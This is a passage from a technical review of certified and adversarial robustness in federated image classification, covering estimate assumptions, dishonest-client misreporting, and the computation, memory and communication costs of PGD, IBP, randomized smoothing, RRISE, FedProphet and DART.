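Nguyen and colleagues assume that the server has the class mix of the images in use, which they consider reasonable because classes are often equally common. That is true of CIFAR-10 by design but would be unusual in a hospital, where most scans may show no disease. In the two-client example, if client A's class makes up only 20% of the images in use, certified accuracy is 48% rather than 60%. If the mix is unknown, certified accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

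The assumption that a class looks alike at every client is more troublesome, because if it fails, the estimate can be wrong even when the class mixes match perfectly. Suppose client A's images all come from one good scanner, and the model can certify only 50% of that class on images from other scanners. The server estimates 60% with $\delta = 0$, but the true figure is close to 45% if most images in use come from those other scanners.

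The CIFAR experiments cannot test this assumption. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, explain that when a dataset is split by label, each client's images of a class are a random sample from the same pool. In real federations, clients produce their data in different ways. Yuan and colleagues compared a split by label with the natural split by writer on handwritten digits. With the split by writer, the clients' class mixes were less uneven, but the images differed more from client to client.

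This difference affected how well the model worked for new clients. Yuan and colleagues held out some clients, as well as some data from each participating client. With the natural split, the model performed worse on the held-out clients than on the held-out data from participating clients. With the split by label there was hardly any gap, and the same was true of CIFAR images split by label. The researchers measured ordinary performance, so the gap in certified accuracy is unknown.

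FedCert certifies on test images from clients that took part in training, so its estimate may be too high for clients that join later. Holding out whole clients from training and testing on them would show whether it is. According to *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025), most theoretical studies still focus on new data from participating clients.

### Why the combined figure is only an estimate

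FedCert's figure estimates the certified accuracy on images that nobody has certified. The estimate can be high enough to exceed the true robust accuracy, so unlike an ordinary certified accuracy, it is not a lower bound.

A lower bound would have to allow for sampling error. In the two-client example, the reweighted 60% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, twice that of the volume-weighted 76%, because client B's 100 images carry half the weight. A 95% lower bound would be about 56%, and it would still depend on both assumptions.

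*Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) adds such allowances in a different task, where clients jointly certify that a language model's accepted answers rarely contain unsupported claims. The bound has separate terms for sampling error, privacy noise and the difference between the calibration data and the data in use. The last term is half the sum of the absolute changes in the clients' shares, plus an allowance for change within each client. It requires no assumption that classes look alike.

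Such protection can greatly lower the guarantee. If half of the future images come from each client in the example, the term for the change in shares is 40 percentage points. Subtracting it from 76% leaves a guarantee of 36%, before the allowance for sampling error. Akter and colleagues found no violations of their bounds in their experiments, but they could never certify their main target of at most 10% errors. When they added privacy noise to other certificates without widening the bounds, 146 to 198 of 200 trials violated the bounds. Clients that want to add noise to their reports to FedCert would face the same problem.

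Even a correct figure for the federation may be a poor guide for a single client. Client B certifies 40% of its images, whether the server reports 60% or 76%. Alfarra and colleagues showed such differences by plotting the minimum and maximum over clients along with the average. A client deciding whether to use the model would do better to look at its own result, provided it has enough test images. Client B's 40% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

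### What a dishonest client could misreport

FedCert relies on numbers that the server can't check without the clients' images. A client could overstate its certified accuracy to get a bad model accepted, understate it to get a good one rejected, or make up a figure to skip certification. It could also test only on easy images.

Reweighting gives some clients more power to distort the federation's figure. If client B falsely reports 90% instead of 40%, the volume-weighted figure rises from 76% to 81%, but the reweighted one rises from 60% to 85%. The clients that hold rare classes have the most influence, and few others can contradict them.

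Lying about the class mix could be even more effective. If the target mix is even, a client that claims an exactly even mix and at least 50 images matches the target on its own, so the server can give it all the weight and obtain $\delta = 0$. With 100 clients, that client would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 random draws. Unless another combination matched just as well, the server would keep one of those draws, and the figure for the whole federation could be whatever that client claimed.

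Research on malicious clients already covers false reports. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) assumes that such clients may send any gradient and any loss value. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) notes that a single malicious client can manipulate an ordinary average, and that most robust replacements require more than half of the reports to be honest.

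*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a filter that could be adapted to check certified accuracies. The server compares the score distributions that clients report and keeps the clients whose distributions are most similar to those of their neighbours. But an honest client with a rare, difficult class would also look unusual. In a federation with many clients like A, the filter might discard client B's true 40% and leave the server with no information about that class.

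## What each defence costs a client in computation

Certification can take far more computation than training, which gives a client good reason to report a made-up certified accuracy if it can. When Alfarra and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among ten clients, each client went through its 5,000 training images 90 times. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, as Park and colleagues assume, this training equals 1.35 million forward passes of a single image. Certifying 500 images with 100,100 noisy copies each took about 50 million forward passes, or 37 times as many. Adversarial training, by contrast, makes training take much more computation but adds none to later predictions.

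### Training cost per batch

The table counts how often a client has to send a minibatch forwards and backwards through the network for one update of the parameters.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise augmentation, one copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Single-step adversarial training | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PGD with $K$ steps | $K+1$ | $K+1$ | 11 for $K=10$ |
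| SmoothAdv, $m$ noisy copies and $T$ steps | $m(T+1)$ | $m(T+1)$ | 6 for $m=T=2$ |
| IBP, certified loss only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| IBP with the ordinary loss | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| IBP with a $K$-step PGD loss | $K+3$ | $K+3$ | 13 for $K=10$ |

Each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to find its gradient. After ten steps, the client makes one more pair of passes to update the parameters, for a total of 11 pairs. SmoothAdv repeats this for every noisy copy, so Chen and colleagues' settings of two copies and two attack steps require 2 × (2 + 1) = 6 pairs. Their other estimator omits the attack's backward passes, which they say makes training two to three times faster.

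IBP needs one pass for the centres of the boxes and one for the radii. Early in training, when the ordinary loss still has some weight, the client also has to pass the original image through the network. It cannot reuse the centres, because after a ReLU the centre of a box may differ from the output for the original image.

*SAFE* combines single-step training with a one-step change to the weights before each update, so it needs three passes in total. The Exp-IBP loss of De Palma and colleagues needs four passes with a single-step attack, while the five-step PGD training it slightly outperformed needs six.

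An attack needs the gradient for the pixels but not for the parameters, and computing the pixel gradient alone takes about half the work of a full backward pass. A client that computes only this half during the attack would spend the equivalent of 23 forward passes on a PGD-10 update, compared with 3 for an ordinary update. The ratio is then about 7.7, instead of the 11 obtained by counting every pass as a full one.

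Total computation also depends on the number of updates. On skewed data, Shah and colleagues' Network-in-Network needed about 800 rounds instead of 300, so with 11 times the computation per update, the whole training run would take about 29 times as much.

### Measured time and energy

In *DART*, Bekdache and Shanbhag (2025) measured the resources used to train a ResNet-18 on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded systems. Their robust methods train clients on altered copies of images to prepare the model for noise, blur and bad weather. None of these methods uses adversarial examples, but the figures show how far operation counts predict actual resource use. All values are relative to FedAvg.

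| Training method | Operations | Time | Energy | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FedProx | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| FedAFA | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.70 |
| FedAugMix | 3.00 | 2.64 | 2.90 | 2.57 |
| FedPrime | 3.00 | 21.46 | 5.73 | 2.57 |

The operation counts are a good guide to time and energy for FedAFA and FedAugMix. FedPrime, however, takes eight times as long as FedAugMix with no more operations. Its average power use was only about a quarter of FedAvg's, so the graphics processor was probably idle most of the time, waiting for the altered images.

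If energy rose in the same proportion for PGD-10, a client would use roughly 8 to 11 times as much as in ordinary training. This estimate is a long extrapolation from methods that perform at most three times as many operations as ordinary training.

Qi and colleagues timed adversarial training for a single client on CIFAR-10. One pass over the data took 380 seconds for a ResNet18 and 6,380 seconds for ViT-L, the largest of their vision transformers. Freezing the pre-trained weights, as in Lorica, cut the times to 300 and 4,390 seconds.

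This saving is only 21% to 31%, even though the client trains just 0.4% as many parameters in the larger network, because every attack step still has to compute gradients through all the layers back to the pixels. Freezing the weights saves only the parameter gradients, which are about a third of the work if the client would otherwise compute them at every step.

### Certification and prediction

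Adversarially trained networks and networks trained with IBP both classify an image in one forward pass. Computing an IBP certificate takes two passes, but certifying networks trained with mixed losses often requires a slower verifier.

A smoothed model makes each prediction by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input. A client that only wants the winning class can use fewer copies than it would need for a certificate. With two competing classes and a 0.1% chance of error, the procedure of Cohen and colleagues returns the winner if it gets at least 67 of 100 votes, or 553 of 1,000, and otherwise abstains.

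According to Park and colleagues, certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took about 110 seconds on one graphics card in the original experiments. At that rate, certifying 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours.

Using fewer copies also lowers the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify. For $n$ copies and a failure probability $\alpha$, it is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

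The table gives this limit for $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, along with the radius when 90% of the copies agree.

| Noisy copies | Radius if all copies agree | Radius if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

At 90% agreement, 1,000 copies give almost nine tenths of the radius that 100,000 give. The extra copies mainly help on easy images, where the vote is nearly unanimous. A client that only needs to know whether an image is safe at a radius of 0.25 could stop early on most images. It would need a confidence bound that accounts for checking the votes repeatedly, because stopping when agreement is high by chance would otherwise raise the failure probability.

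Even so, certificates take a lot of computation for a phone. A device in Chen and colleagues' experiment took part in about 15 rounds on average and trained on 600 images in each. Each image took the equivalent of 18 forward passes, so the device's whole share of the training came to about 162,000 passes, fewer than two certificates with 100,000 copies each would need.

Which defence requires less computation overall depends on how often the client uses the model. For one of Alfarra and colleagues' ten clients, training with PGD-10 would take the equivalent of 13.5 million more forward passes than training with noise augmentation. If the smoothed model then classifies 1,000 noisy copies of the input for each prediction, the extra computation cancels this saving after about 13,500 predictions, or about 136,000 with 100 copies. A hospital that classifies a few scans a day might never reach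 either number, while a camera that classifies several frames a second would reach both within a day or so.

### Replacing the vote with an estimate

RRISE, Park and colleagues' method of predicting the vote in one pass, does its sampling before deployment. On CIFAR-10, its second network learns from the vote shares of 10,000 noisy copies of each of the 50,000 training images. Computing these shares takes about 500 million forward passes, so RRISE saves computation only after about 50,000 certificates.

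Other methods reduce the average number of copies by stopping early on some images. Park and colleagues put the break-even point against two of these methods at about 211,000 and 181,000 certificates on CIFAR-10. Those figures are for loose settings, where the two methods use 2,373 and 2,758 copies on average. With the stricter settings in their main comparison, where the methods use 5,883 and 7,281 copies, the same formula gives break-even points of about 85,000 and 69,000.

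In a federation, each client would have to compute the vote shares for its own images. With 5,000 images, this takes 50 million passes, the same as certifying 500 images in the usual way. A client that fine-tunes its model has to recompute the vote shares, because they were computed with the old parameters.

RRISE's guarantee is also weaker. The second network may overestimate the top class's share of the vote, so RRISE subtracts a safety margin $\delta$ from the network's estimate $q$ and certifies the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q-\delta)$. It chooses $\delta$ on separate images so that $q-\delta$ is too high for at most a given fraction of new images, which was 25% in the main experiments.

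Unlike the 0.1% in ordinary smoothing, which applies to every image, this failure rate is an average over images that resemble the calibration set. Most failures could therefore occur in one rare class, which would be a serious problem for a client whose images are mainly from that class.

A lower failure rate requires a larger margin. Since $q$ cannot exceed 1, the margins Park and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 limit the radius.

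| Permitted failure rate | Margin $\delta$ | Largest possible radius at $\sigma=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.06 |

At a failure probability of 1%, RRISE can certify less than a fifth of the radius that can be certified with 100 noisy copies at a failure probability of 0.1%.

Park and colleagues report that the certified accuracy of RRISE stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing's. I doubt this figure, because their certified accuracy does not change with the margin. On CIFAR-100 at a failure rate of 1%, the margin is 0.76, so the lower bound on the vote share is at most 0.24. No image should count as certified, but the paper still lists a certified accuracy of 33.91%. The published percentages probably ignore the margin, so the true ones may be lower. The saving in forward passes doesn't depend on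 these accuracy figures.

### Memory on small devices

PGD steps run one after another, so they need little more memory than ordinary training. IBP roughly doubles the number of intermediate values a client has to store, as does SmoothAdv with two noisy copies unless the client processes the copies one at a time.

Memory is still a problem for adversarial training because robust models tend to be large. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 to train a small network and a VGG16, which needs five times as much memory. The small network had 66.57% clean accuracy and 54.33% accuracy under PGD. The VGG16 had 79.74% and 56.76%, so using the larger network mostly improved clean accuracy.

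Training the VGG16 takes an estimated 302 MB of memory. Many devices have more than that, but Tang and colleagues assumed that other programs leave at most a fifth of a device's memory free. A client without enough free memory can move data between memory and storage, but with PGD-10 it has to repeat these transfers for each of the 11 passes.

FedProphet avoids the transfers by training the network in pieces. The server divides the VGG16 into seven modules that each need no more than 60 MB. Training then goes as follows:

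1. Clients train the first module with a temporary linear classifier attached to its output, using PGD on the images at a radius of 8/255.
2. When accuracy stops improving, the server freezes the module and collects from the clients how far attacks can move its output.
3. Clients train the next module on these outputs, with PGD now altering the outputs instead of the pixels. The server adjusts the attack radius during training to keep a steady balance between clean and attacked accuracy.
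4. The process repeats until the last module is finished. Clients with more memory and speed train several modules at once.

Without the last step, the stronger clients' extra work, clean accuracy fell from 77.79% to 71.66% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.04% to 14.67% on Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs in 256 classes.

Tang and colleagues compared FedProphet with joint training in a simulation of 100 clients with skewed class mixes. In joint training, clients train the whole network and swap data when necessary. In the "weaker" settings, slow devices with little memory took part more often. The joint training times below were calculated from the reported speed-ups.

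| Setting | Joint training: clean / PGD | FedProphet: clean / PGD | Training time: joint → FedProphet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, balanced devices | 79.74% / 56.76% | 77.79% / 59.22% | 61 → 26 hours |
| CIFAR-10, weaker devices | 79.74% / 56.76% | 76.47% / 59.51% | 95 → 50 hours |
| Caltech-256, balanced devices | 46.56% / 19.76% | 45.04% / 19.74% | 108 → 10 hours |
| Caltech-256, weaker devices | 46.56% / 19.76% | 43.39% / 14.93% | 133 → 17 hours |

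FedProphet's accuracy is comparable or better in the first three rows, but in the last row its accuracy under attack is almost five points lower. Tang and colleagues nevertheless describe it as comparable or better in every setting. The joint model had 55.01% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, far above SFAT's 31.66%, so it is safer to compare FedProphet with its own baseline than with other studies.

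The method is faster because it avoids transfers; it does not reduce the arithmetic much. If every module took as many rounds as joint training, clients would perform about 12% more operations in total, because they also run each batch through the frozen modules. A client with enough memory for the whole network would therefore gain little.

FedProphet does not provide certificates, although its theory comes close to the subject. If an attack can move each module's output only a limited distance, and the next module tolerates that distance, then the whole network is robust. To limit the distance, Tang and colleagues add a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|z\|_2^2$ on the output $z$. An attack that raises the loss by at most $c$ can then move $z$ by no more than

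$$\frac{g}{\mu} + \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\mu} + \frac{g^2}{\mu^2}}$$

where $g$ is the length of the loss gradient at the clean output. Their setting was $\mu = 10^{-5}$. Even with $g = 0$ and $c = 0.1$, the penalty alone would allow a distance of 141. The clients also estimate the largest rise in loss with PGD, which can miss worse attacks, and train later modules against smaller changes than the theory requires.

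Another option is to run adversarial training only on clients with enough compute. In FedRBN, one of the baselines, the other clients train normally and receive some robustness through the batch normalization statistics. On CIFAR-10 with balanced devices, FedRBN reached 84.81% clean accuracy but only 39.82% under AutoAttack, about 15 points below joint training. On Caltech-256, its accuracy under AutoAttack was zero.

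Qi and colleagues reduced the memory needed for adversarial training by freezing weights. For ViT-B, a mid-sized transformer, memory fell from 4.86 GB to 1.57 GB, and accuracy under attack rose from 59.02% to 62.10%. For the smaller ResNet18, memory fell from 1.25 GB to 0.49 GB, but accuracy under attack fell from 54.36% to 46.73%.

### Moving robust training to the server

Bekdache and Shanbhag remove the extra work from the clients altogether. In DART, clients train normally, and every few rounds the server makes the averaged model more robust with public, unlabelled images. It keeps a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trains a student on two losses:

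$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_s) + \alpha\,\mathrm{JS}(p_s, p_{s,1}, p_{s,2})$$

The first term keeps the student's predictions $p_s$ close to the teacher's predictions $p_t$, which preserves what the clients have learned. The second penalises differences between the student's predictions for an image and for two randomly altered versions of it. (KL and JS are standard measures of the difference between probability distributions, and $\alpha$ here is a weight.)

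DART is designed for common corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather. A model that handles these well may still fail against an image change chosen to fool it. The paper's theorem bounds the student's error only on clean images.

A server could use the same arrangement for the defences in this comparison by replacing the random alterations with PGD examples or Gaussian noise and using the teacher's predictions in place of the missing labels. It is not yet clear how much robustness would carry over from public photographs to a hospital's scans. With smoothing, clients could measure the result by certifying the finished model on their own images, but they would still have to run it on noisy copies of each image.

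### Communication

Attacks and interval bounds do not make a client's update larger, so communication depends mainly on the size of the network and the number of rounds. At four bytes each, the 84.84 million trainable parameters of ViT-B come to about 339 MB, which would take almost six minutes to send each round at the 1 MB/s upload speed that McMahan and colleagues assumed for phones. Qi and colleagues' matrices have 1.04 million trainable parameters and would take about four seconds. They report that, overall, Lorica communicates up to 68 times more efficiently than competing methods.

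FedProphet's speed-ups don't count communication time. Joint training ran for 500 rounds, while FedProphet allows up to 500 for each of its seven modules, although it starts the next module early if accuracy stops improving. A client that uploads one module at a time would send no more data in total than under joint training, apart from the small temporary classifiers. But training might take up to seven times as many rounds, and phones that take part only while charging may not be available for that many.
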